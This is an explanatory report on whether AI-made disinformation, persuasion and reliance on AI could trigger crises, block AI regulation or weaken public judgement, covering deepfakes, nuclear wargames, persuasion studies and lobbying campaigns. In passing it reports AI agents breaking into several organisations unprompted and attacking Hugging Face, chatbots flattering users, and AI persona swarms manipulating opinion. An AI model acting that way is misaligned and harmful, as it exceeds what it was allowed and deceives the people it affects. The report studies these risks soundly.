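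The earliest case is the Southport attack of 2024, after which false stories about the attacker contributed to riots. *Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026), an article by one of the report's authors, traces the original falsehood to Channel3Now, an AI-driven website that gathered and rewrote news with little human editing. The website's owners appear to have wanted money. The report found more than 2,000 AI sites that look like news sites, according to *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit* (Regent, 2026). Other people used AI more deliberately, to make songs that called on listeners to "hunt down" groups they associated with the killer.

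After a car drove into a crowd at Liverpool FC's victory parade in 2025, 40% of the speculation that the driver was an immigrant or asylum seeker came from inauthentic accounts, which seemed to be run for revenue. Falsehoods like these could appear in a military crisis without any enemy planting them, and a government that traced them to a foreign website might wrongly conclude that a rival was behind them.

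The 15 cases don't show how much difference AI made. The researchers picked crises in which AI content appeared, so we can't use them to compare how often crises turn violent with and without it. In Southport, people were already spreading rumours without AI. Riots are also a poor guide to wars, because a few hundred angry people can start a riot, whereas a war normally requires a decision by a government with its own sources of information.

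### Fakes in wartime

Recent wars have produced many AI-made falsehoods. Stockwell reports that both sides in the 2025 Israel–Iran conflict circulated AI-generated videos of missile strikes on cities, which may have confused civilians looking for safety. The Debrief describes how pro-Iranian campaigns during the 2026 war with Iran spread AI-made and misleading images and falsely claimed that the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln had been destroyed. GovCon Wire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts* mentions a fake image of a downed American refuelling aircraft and a TikTok video, with millions of views, of an Israeli fighter being shot down.

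The volume of AI-generated false content in wars has probably grown. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* says that early in the Israel–Hamas war, AI content made up only a small fraction of the misleading material, and much of the rest was old footage with new captions. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How the Current Conflict Is Accelerating AI-Powered Information Warfare* reports that fabricated videos and suspected fake satellite images from the 2026 conflict appear to have had hundreds of millions of views.

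Nobody appears to have shown that any of these fakes changed a military decision. That is only weak evidence that none did, since governments keep their briefings secret and a commander who fell for a fake would have little reason to admit it. But most of them are likely to fail, because commanders can check claims about their own forces. If a fake shows a US carrier sinking, for example, the Navy can call the ship, even if the public is fooled. Fakes about an enemy's plans are harder to check, and a government outside the fighting may have no quick way to check either kind.

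In December 2016, long before today's AI tools, a website published an invented story in which an Israeli minister threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, apparently believed the crude forgery and replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry said that the story was false, and the exchange went no further. In a real crisis, Asif's reply could have been mistaken for a signal, though posting a tweet is a much smaller step than giving an order to the armed forces.

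Fakes may also help a government deny what it has done. The Cipher Brief's *When Deepfakes Become Doctrine* argues that Iran circulates obviously synthetic material so that people will doubt authentic evidence of its actions. Internet connectivity in Iran had fallen to about 1% of normal by early March, which also made authentic evidence scarce. The argument about Iran's purpose is partly speculation, but the effect would be a wartime case of the liar's dividend, in which the existence of fakes makes real evidence easier to dismiss.

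### Errors by a government's own AI tools

So far the falsehoods have mostly come from people who wanted to deceive someone or make money, but a government's own AI tools could also mislead it without anyone intending to. Lin (2025) treats the two problems separately in slides for a talk, *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. An adversary might use AI to expose decision-makers to disinformation, while a country's own use of AI creates what he calls operational risk.

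Analysts can often expose a fake by finding out who posted it. Checking sources may not expose a bad summary, because the summary can be based on genuine documents and reach a leader through a trusted channel. To catch the error, someone has to compare the summary with the originals, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. If a tool gets one sentence in a hundred wrong and its errors are independent, a 50-sentence briefing has about a 40% chance of containing at least one error.

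Public AI tools have already made mistakes of this kind. Stockwell reports that during the India–Pakistan conflict of 2025, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, misidentified old footage of an airport in Sudan as an Indian missile strike on a Pakistani airbase. After the shooting of the American activist Charlie Kirk, people used AI to sharpen blurry FBI pictures of the suspect, and some of the results changed the shape of his face and his shirt. An analyst who sharpened a blurry satellite photograph in the same way might see a missile launcher that wasn't there. Chatbots also draw on viral posts, which may themselves be AI-made, so fake content from one AI tool can mislead another.

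Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that AI supported intelligence analysis and planning in Iran, while nuclear uses of AI have become a lower priority at the Pentagon. AI may still affect nuclear decisions. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had explicitly promised to keep humans in control of these decisions, but warned that non-nuclear military AI could also affect the conditions in which leaders make them. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* raises the concern that AI tools could give leaders false confidence in what they are told.

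AI tools could also help in a crisis. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, writes that American early-warning systems are already semi-automated and that AI could improve how they process and verify information. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* suggests that AI might help a president cope with more information than any staff could read in time. A fair test would compare AI summaries with those written by exhausted officers. The AI might well do better, at least until an enemy learned what kinds of false report it was likely to accept.

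### What a simulated crisis shows

In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a crisis simulation in which language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites this figure as part of a sceptical argument.

In the simulation, a model could get a false signal of its opponent's intentions, because the program had a small probability of replacing a chosen move with a more aggressive one. Only the model whose move was replaced was told that it was an accident. Its opponent was shown just the action and had to infer whether it was deliberate, much as a real government would.

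*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that these accidents could only make a crisis worse and happened only after a game had reached the nuclear threshold. Even a 5% chance of an accident on each eligible move would produce at least one in 64% of games with 20 such moves. According to the post, accidents led to full-scale nuclear war twice as often as a model's own choice did.

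The simulation shows that language models playing leaders can be quick to use nuclear weapons, which is a good reason not to let them order nuclear strikes. It shows little about whether a deepfake would mislead a human president, because it had no human players and didn't test fabricated news. To measure the effect of false information, researchers could run the same games with and without a false report and compare how often they ended in war. They would also need to run the games with human players.

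### How strong are the safeguards?

Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that a fake could start a nuclear war. AI Frontiers argues that leaders are unlikely to hand launch decisions to AI. Leaders also don't learn of a missile attack from social media. The United States uses infrared satellites and ground radars to look for one, and a convincing video can't make those sensors detect a missile, though an enemy might try to interfere with the warning system itself.

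People have discounted false alarms before. In 1979, computers running a training scenario by mistake showed American officers what looked like a massive Soviet attack. The officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no attack. In 1983, a Soviet system wrongly reported an American strike, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, as Erin Dumbacher recounts in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025).

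This record is reassuring, but it is biased toward cases that ended well, because if someone had acted on one of these alarms, there might be nobody left to study it. Petrov's reasoning also depended on his expectations. His system showed only a handful of missiles, and he thought a real attack would involve far more. After a week of convincing reports that America was planning a small first strike, he might have believed the same alarm.

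Bayes' rule, which the regulator used earlier, shows how much such expectations could matter. Suppose a sensor detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm 1% of the time when there is no attack. On a quiet day, officers might put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100,000. An alarm would raise that to about 0.1%, and they would probably conclude that it was false. If a week of false reports had already raised their estimate to 1 in 100, the same alarm would raise it to 50%, even though the sensor was working exactly as before.

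A second sensor of the same quality, whose errors are unrelated to the first's, would solve most of this problem. If it detects nothing, the estimate falls from 50% back to 1%. The sceptics are therefore right as long as somebody has time to check the second sensor and believes it. Digi24's *Apocalipsa deepfake și „halucinațiile” inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian account of Dumbacher's essay, notes that American and Russian leaders may have only minutes to decide, since both countries can launch while an attack is still in the air. American law doesn't require the president to consult anyone first.

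The evidence doesn't establish Lin's strongest claim, made in the Genetic Literacy Project excerpt, that synthetic content shapes early assessments and briefings, "often with more impact than traditional intelligence". In the dirty bomb case, three governments rejected the falsehood almost at once. The wartime fakes of 2025 and 2026 are known mainly for how many people saw them, and view counts don't show that viewers believed them, let alone that they influenced assessments or briefings.

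A weaker version of his argument is more convincing. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, worry about AI flooding leaders with information and speeding up escalation, neither of which requires a perfect forgery. Early impressions and public pressure could lead a government to move forces or raise an alert. These decisions need less proof than a nuclear launch, and leaders can tell themselves they are reversible. Each one makes the next false alarm more believable. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood* lists the size of the risk from degraded information as an open question, and the cases since then don't provide an estimate. They do suggest that AI-made fakes are more likely to contribute to a war through several ordinary military decisions than through a single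 order to launch.

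## Does AI-made disinformation change beliefs, and could it block action on AI risk?

A false report in a military crisis can be dangerous even if it misleads only a few people for a few hours. Disinformation could stop a country from regulating AI only if it swayed many voters, or enough legislators, and kept them swayed for months. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's argument, in which polarised voters elect legislatures that can't act on serious dangers, depends on AI being able to influence opinion on that scale.

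### What chatbots can do in an experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model that was trying to change their minds, and rated the statement again. Compared with a control group, models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41% more persuasive when it talked to people than when they read a 200-word message it had written.

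Tailoring arguments to voters' personal details, which many people fear will make AI persuasive, added only about 0.4 points. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training computation. Training methods could matter more. The researchers took a small model that anyone can download and trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of its possible replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. A company's restrictions on its own chatbot therefore won't keep this ability away from propagandists.

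Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and rated 81% of them accurate. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model and methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. When they told one model to invent facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods look like a by-product of making so many claims.

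In a second project, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer chatbots with skilled people. Their preprint, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, covers four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the results in points on the 100-point scale.

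| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI seems to have won because it said more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had made things up.

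In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. In the 2025 experiments, around 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed people from the newer experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect on opinions, or any effect on donations from either the AI or the humans. A lasting shift of 1.9 points from a single chat is still impressive, but much less alarming than the initial 12.9.

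### Why many researchers expect less from it

The researchers paid people to take part, and a typical conversation about politics lasted 14 minutes. It is unclear how many voters would talk to a chatbot about politics for that long by choice. The average shift in a population is roughly

share of people reached × shift in each person reached.

If a campaign got 1% of voters to have one such conversation each, average opinion would shift by about 0.13 points at first, and about 0.02 points of that shift would remain some months later. For a one-point shift to remain after that long, the campaign would have to talk to more than half of all voters. Repeated conversations might do more, but nobody knows yet whether their effects accumulate.

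Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made a broader case for scepticism in a 2023 essay about fears that AI would make misinformation more plentiful, convincing and personalised. They mainly argued that misinformation is already plentiful and that demand limits its spread more than supply does. People who want false stories can easily find them, and most other people rarely look. The philosopher Dan Williams similarly argues that people seek out stories that justify what they already feel. On this view, false stories are often more a symptom of distrust and hostility than a cause.

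There is good evidence that exposure to disinformation is concentrated. During the 2016 American election, Russia's Internet Research Agency used human operators to run a large operation on Twitter. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1% of users saw 70% of the operation's content, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The people who see the most propaganda may already agree with it, so there is less to change.

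The 2024 elections gave the sceptics more support. Simon and Altay (2025) conclude in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that AI did not have the large effects people had predicted, and that traditional sources of influence overshadowed it. Up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. But the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI altered election results that year, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. The security researcher Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders reached a similar view, as Schneier on Security's *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy* reports.

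The argument about reach is much weaker for small audiences than for mass ones. A campaign would need only twenty conversations to reach every member of a twenty-person legislative committee. It would still have to get the members' attention, and politicians face experienced lobbyists every week. But when a few people make a decision, the AI's advantage per conversation matters more than the size of its audience.

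### Swarms of AI personas

Schroeder and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers, think that AI could overcome the limits of the 2016 operation. They describe a "malicious AI swarm" as a set of AI agents that

- keep lasting identities and memories,
- pursue a shared goal while varying what they write,
- adapt to people's reactions as they happen,
- need little human supervision, and
- can work across several platforms.

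An ordinary botnet is a group of automated accounts that mostly repeat the same messages, which makes it fairly easy to detect. A swarm of AI personas could be harder to spot. Suppose a state assembly is considering an AI safety bill. One persona in a parents' group says it is worried that the bill will close a school tutoring service. Another, in a forum for small businesses, complains about paperwork. A third tells conservatives that the bill is censorship. Each has spent months posting about other things. The operator lets them try hundreds of arguments, and they repeat whichever get a response.

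The aim would be to make people think that everyone else had turned against the bill, because people often judge an issue by what others around them seem to believe. A hundred neighbours who separately reach the same opinion are decent evidence for it, but a hundred personas run by one operator provide no such independent evidence. Swarms could also harass researchers or officials until they stopped speaking in public. Schroeder and colleagues present these as possibilities, and add that platforms, governments and growing public suspicion could limit them.

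Observations so far fall short of the theory. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), an October preprint about Africa, finds that the components of swarms are emerging, but that nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. It distinguishes these swarms from botnets and from groups of invented personas that people still direct.

Most known operations are of the simpler kinds. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their stories. They placed almost 100 articles in real small and medium-sized outlets, according to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. The operation was skilful, but people planned and ran it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a Russia-linked operation that promoted a sham institute that listed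 famous scholars as experts. Of the 36 articles investigators checked on the institute's website, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet.

In the closest thing to a field test of AI personas, academic researchers secretly ran AI accounts that argued with Reddit users. *How Far Did They Go? (2026)*, a later analysis of the comments, describes objections to both the secrecy and the fabricated identities. Reddit banned the accounts, and the draft paper on the experiment was taken down. The experiment shows that AI accounts can join a real debate, but it isn't reliable evidence of how many minds they changed.

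### The 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of November 2026, held after Simon and Altay wrote their paper, were a harder test. Spending on AI-made political advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. Two Democrats targeted by these advertisements won their races. One advertisement showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11", and another showed James Talarico, in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon.

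KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the money behind such ads supported Republicans, many of whom lost. A Democratic strategist thought the ads often failed because they were absurd. A Texas voter remembered thinking an ad was clearly fake but couldn't recall its content.

Covert accounts appear to have done no better. Cyabra, which sells social media monitoring, studied about 274,000 posts about six campaigns and judged that roughly one in nine showed signs of inauthentic activity. Yet real users accounted for 99.8% of views on X, which suggests that the fake accounts had a small audience. UA.News' *Fake bots targeted candidates in five U.S. states* (2026) adds that there is no evidence that the accounts changed votes. CNA cites an analysis of three China-linked groups of accounts whose posts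 drew attention mainly from one another.

The midterms are good evidence against a very large effect, though they can't rule out a modest one. The Democrats won by a landslide, as many polls had predicted, and an effect of a point or two from advertising would be hard to detect in a swing that large. Nobody knows how the same Republicans would have done without AI ads. Most of these ads were fixed messages, which the experiments found less persuasive than conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues mention reports that campaigns and covert operations now use AI for text conversations with voters. A trial in which a campaign started such conversations with a random half of its list would be better evidence about the danger than any number of crude videos.

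Evidence since 2025 shows that chatbots are more persuasive than most sceptics would probably have guessed. But a huge increase in AI-made political content had no visible effect on who won elections. Both can be true because it is still hard to get people to pay attention to persuasive content, even though it is now easy to produce.

Voters may go to chatbots themselves, though. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026) cites a survey in which one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot. That would remove the problem of reach, but the company that trains the chatbot decides how it answers, and a foreign propagandist may have little influence over that. Ahmed reports that in tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracies. They were much worse at recognising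 AI-made images, audio and video, sometimes including their own.

### The liar's dividend

Fakes can do damage even if nobody believes them, and a small calculation shows how they create the liar's dividend.

Suppose a recording appears in which the head of an AI company seems to admit hiding a dangerous test result. Before hearing it, you think there is a 50% chance that the company hid one. If it did, there is a 20% chance that a genuine recording would leak. When only one accused company in a thousand faces a convincing fake, the recording makes you 99.5% sure of the company's guilt. When one in ten does, the same recording makes you only about 74% sure. Convincing fakes can therefore help a guilty company even if nobody is fooled or reasons badly, because they make genuine recordings weaker evidence.

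Some experimental evidence supports the effect. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, who read or watched reports of real political scandals. Politicians who falsely called a written report misinformation kept more support than those who did not respond. The same claim did not help politicians when the report was on video. But the researchers collected their data before realistic AI video became common, so the reassuring result for video may not last.

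Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that election results can't show the gradual loss of trust that fakes cause. This is a reasonable criticism of studies that look only at votes. But his claim that fakes gradually reduce trust is hard to test, because distrust of institutions was growing in many countries long before AI could make a convincing video.

For AI risk, the liar's dividend is probably most dangerous when a warning depends on one person's evidence. A leaked document or recording might be the only sign that a company had ignored a serious failure. The company could call it a fake, and outsiders might need weeks to establish the truth. Evidence from several independent sources is harder to dismiss. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI could hardly have denied it for long, because Hugging Face had its own logs.

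### Manufactured doubt

Companies can also block a regulation by persuading people that the science behind it is unsettled. American tobacco companies are the best-known example. In January 1954, as evidence grew that smoking caused lung cancer, they published a "Frank Statement" in hundreds of newspapers and promised to fund research on smoking and health. For decades they paid for studies of other possible causes, promoted friendly scientists and called for more research. An executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the industry had defrauded the public.

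The tobacco companies could make action seem premature by keeping enough people unsure about the danger of cigarettes, without having to convince anyone that cigarettes were safe. The lobbyists in the earlier example did much the same when they lowered the regulator's starting estimate of danger.

Baum (2018), in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, considers whether people could use doubt about superintelligence in the same way. Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, thought most of the scepticism at the time was honest intellectual debate, but he worried that companies facing regulation would have a motive to promote it. His second paper that year, on countering misinformation about superintelligence, puts more emphasis on preventing its spread because psychologists have found misinformation difficult to correct once people believe it, the institute explains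 in Baum's *October Newsletter*.

Baum's comparison with tobacco companies fits better when AI companies cast doubt on facts they already have, such as test results and incident records, than when people doubt claims about superintelligence. If a company knew that its agents had broken into other computers but paid experts to say that such things couldn't happen, it would be manufacturing doubt as tobacco companies did about deaths that doctors could count. Nobody has built superintelligence, so someone who doubts that it is possible, or that it would be dangerous, isn't denying a measurement. A government that treated all such doubt as misinformation would silence people who might turn out to be right.

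AI also differs from tobacco in that part of the industry spends money to warn people about its own product, as it did in the campaigns of 2025 and 2026.

### Campaigns over AI regulation

Much of the fight over AI regulation has been open lobbying. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political group that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In October 2025 it set up an offshoot, Build American AI, to advertise the case for federal AI rules in place of state ones, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Arguing publicly for federal rules is not in itself deceptive.

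NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the midterms. Public First, a rival network with funding from Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million to support candidates who want stricter AI rules. Their most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who sponsored New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June even though his side spent more.

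Some of the spending was harder to trace. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained to the Federal Election Commission about two super PACs that Leading the Future largely finances. The group alleges that they hid who received their money by passing over 90% of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies (Birnbaum, 2026). By late October the network had sent more than $30 million through such companies, according to an Intercept investigation summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Hiding payments makes it harder for voters to judge who is talking to them, though it isn't the same as spreading falsehoods.

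Build American AI moved closer to deception with a campaign on TikTok and Instagram. WIRED reported that it had used contractors to recruit influencers, whose posts did not disclose that they were advertisements. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) condemned the campaign and said it particularly targeted left-leaning influencers. The Tech Oversight Project is a campaign group, and its headline may overstate who paid. OpenAI and Palantir said they had not funded Build American AI or Leading the Future, according to FOMO Daily's *AI money is moving from the lab to the voter’s feed*. Brockman's support for Leading the Future is separate from any support from OpenAI.

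Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* describes another case, in which about a dozen conservative influencers began, in the same week, to attack a bill to keep advanced AI chips from America's adversaries. Many of their posts were suspiciously alike, and also false or misleading. A similar burst of posts then opposed a Florida bill, HB 1007. In *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*, Model Republic suspects a marketing firm called Influenceable, partly because several of the same accounts had promoted its other projects. The overlap is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that Influenceable or anyone else paid for the posts.

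None of these campaigns needed AI to write its material, although AI could make the next one cheaper. In California, someone used CiviClick, an AI-powered advocacy platform, to generate more than 20,000 public comments against clean-air standards, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation described in CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney* (2026). Campaigners allege that the comments used residents' names without their consent. Senator Christopher Cabaldon's office claims in *Bill to Stop AI Bots from Flooding Public Comment Moves Forward* that such floods of messages have swayed important votes in the state, though Cabaldon was promoting a bill on the subject and so had a reason to stress their influence.

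Fake public comments were used before chatbots were common. Tech Policy Press' *Fake net neutrality comment campaign a harbinger of automated disinformation to come* recounts how broadband companies paid for a 2017 campaign that sent the Federal Communications Commission 8.5 million fake comments about its net neutrality rules, about 40% of all the comments it received. The commission repealed the rules, but its chairman had announced that he wanted to repeal them before most of the comments arrived. The fake comments gave him something to cite in support of repeal but probably didn't change his mind.

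### The charge that warnings are the misinformation

Critics of the AI safety movement believe that the misleading claims come from the movement itself. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research and advocacy group, is among those who argue that talk of existential risk distracts policymakers from present harms and helps the industry. Politicians have limited time, the argument goes, so attention to hypothetical superintelligence may leave less time for laws on surveillance or discrimination. Calling a product powerful enough to end the world is also flattering publicity for it. And if governments license only companies with large safety teams, the rules may protect the biggest firms from competition.

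Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes a version of this charge, citing Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, now part of the AI Security Institute, as a sign that governments focus on speculative dangers. An earlier Carnegie Endowment commentary (2023) argued that AI was less revolutionary than it seemed because humans still did much of the work behind its most impressive results. That objection was fair in 2023 but is harder to make after the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into several organisations without anyone telling them to.

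The critics are right that companies can gain from frightening stories. The clearest example is the claim that China is about to win an AI race, which companies use to argue against regulation. But warnings about loss of control probably don't serve the industry in general, since its richest super PAC spent $8 million against the politician who wrote a safety law. The companies' interests also differ. Anthropic might benefit from strict rules that it already follows, while its rivals would bear the cost of complying.

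A motive for making a claim does not settle whether the claim is true. Fire-alarm companies profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Congress in 2024 that policymakers often treated human-level AI as science fiction or marketing, while the engineers building it took it entirely seriously. If she was right, dismissing all such talk as marketing could be a serious mistake.

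### Has a falsehood stopped any law?

To show that disinformation blocked a measure, somebody would have to identify a false claim and show that people whose votes mattered believed it and would have acted differently if they hadn't. No case from the fights over AI regulation clearly meets that standard.

California's SB 1047 may be the closest example of false claims blocking action on AI risk. State senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required safety precautions from developers of the largest AI models. Some opponents falsely claimed that developers could go to prison if they failed to foresee how others would misuse a model. The criminal penalty was for lying in sworn statements, and Wiener removed it before the final vote. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His stated reason was that it covered models according to their size, whether or not people used them in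 risky settings. Companies with money at stake certainly put pressure on him, and the false claim may have added to it. A year later he signed a lighter safety law, also by Wiener, so any delay the falsehoods caused lasted about a year.

Other laws passed despite heavy opposition. In 2025, after a late lobbying push, Republican senators proposed a moratorium on state AI laws, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. The Standard notes that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, won seats in Congress in 2026. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Rutinel made his support for state AI laws central to his campaign.

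Public opinion doesn't seem to be the obstacle either. By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do more harm than good, according to the exit poll that NDTV Profit cites, so advertising had evidently not reassured them. But much of their concern was about data centres and hacking, and a voter who worries about electricity bills may not support limits on training dangerous models. Misinformation could still matter by directing public anger towards measures that do little about catastrophic risk.

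Interests explain most of what has happened more simply than disinformation does. Companies want to avoid costs, states want investment, and some legislators think early rules would do more harm than good. A politician who saw $8 million spent on defeating Alex Bores might drop a similar bill without believing anything false about AI.

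## Does reliance on AI weaken a society's ability to correct its errors?

California's governor vetoed one AI safety bill and signed another a year later. Legislatures can often recover from a mistake like this, as long as somebody notices it and can try again. Reliance on AI could slowly make people worse at noticing mistakes, even if nobody lies. Grey and Segerie describe a gradual decline in which each use of AI does little harm, but all the uses together weaken how a society produces and checks knowledge.

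### How AI could weaken judgement

Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, name three mechanisms. AI can persuade and manipulate people, sometimes unintentionally, as when a chatbot flatters its users by agreeing with them. It also encourages cognitive offloading, or leaving mental work to a tool. And it creates feedback loops, in which people and AI systems learn from each other's output and the range of ideas narrows.

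Yang and colleagues argue that these mechanisms probably amplify one another. For example, an official assessing the risk of a new AI system might ask a chatbot to summarise the evidence. Because she hasn't read the evidence herself, she is easier to persuade. She publishes the chatbot's argument in a government report, and developers train later models on that report. The next official who asks gets the same argument, now backed by a government source. Any error in the first answer would therefore gain authority without anyone having checked it.

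Yang and colleagues describe such a decline as a risk and do not predict that it will happen. They also think AI could be "an unprecedented lever" for improving how people form beliefs, though not by default.

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a peer-reviewed philosophy paper, predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than any human without becoming reliably truthful. This could harm even people who enjoy a good argument, because it would make beliefs formed through argument less reasonable to trust. Suppose you are undecided about a claim, and an adviser can convince you 80% of the time when it is true and 20% when it is false. Being convinced should then raise your confidence from 50% to 80%. If an AI could convince you 99% of the time whether or not the claim was true, being convinced should leave your confidence at 50%.

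Relying on AI can also make a group worse at catching errors even as each member becomes better informed. If nine advisers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right about 98% of the time. If they all start to repeat the answers of an AI model that is right 90% of the time, each adviser becomes more accurate, but the group's accuracy falls to 90%. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) calls this kind of similarity an epistemic "monoculture", in which people gather information, frame problems and weigh evidence in similar ways.

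*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a change in habits that might weaken a society's ability to correct its errors, in which people stop asking what the evidence supports and start asking which answer sounds right. The paper attributes this partly to AI systems having no internal means of holding or revising beliefs. That claim is contested, but the worry about users doesn't depend on it, since a minister can accept a polished answer from a human consultant just as uncritically.

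### A model of knowledge collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) shows how a society could lose its shared knowledge even if AI gave only good advice. The working paper is purely theoretical and has not been peer reviewed.

In the model, everyone has to estimate two things, one general and one specific. A doctor, for example, needs to know about a disease and about her patient, and knowledge about the patient is worthless without knowledge about the disease. She chooses how much effort e to put into learning, and that effort subtracts e^α / α from her payoff, where α is greater than 1. Her effort teaches her about the patient and also produces a little general knowledge, which her community pools and passes on. Her contribution to the pool is too small to affect her results, so she ignores it when deciding how hard to work.

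Acemoglu and colleagues measure knowledge by its precision, which is high when estimates cluster closely around the truth. Let X be the precision of the community's general knowledge and τ the precision of the AI's advice about the patient. The precision of everything the doctor knows about the patient is then

Y = (what she knew at the start) + λe + τ,

where λ is how much she learns about the patient per unit of effort. If G(X) and G(Y) are the chances that her two estimates are close enough to the truth, both are right with probability G(X) × G(Y).

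More general knowledge (a higher X) gives the doctor more reason to work, because knowing the patient is more useful when she understands the disease. A higher τ weakens that incentive, because the AI's advice replaces her effort by giving her most of what she would have learned.

General knowledge also goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear. If Σ² measures how fast the world changes and K is how much pooled knowledge a unit of effort yields, then

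1 / X(next period) = 1 / (X + Ke) + Σ².

A doctor with good AI advice makes better decisions with less work. But she adds less to the general knowledge that doctors share, so the next generation begins with less of it. That makes their own effort less worthwhile, and they add even less.

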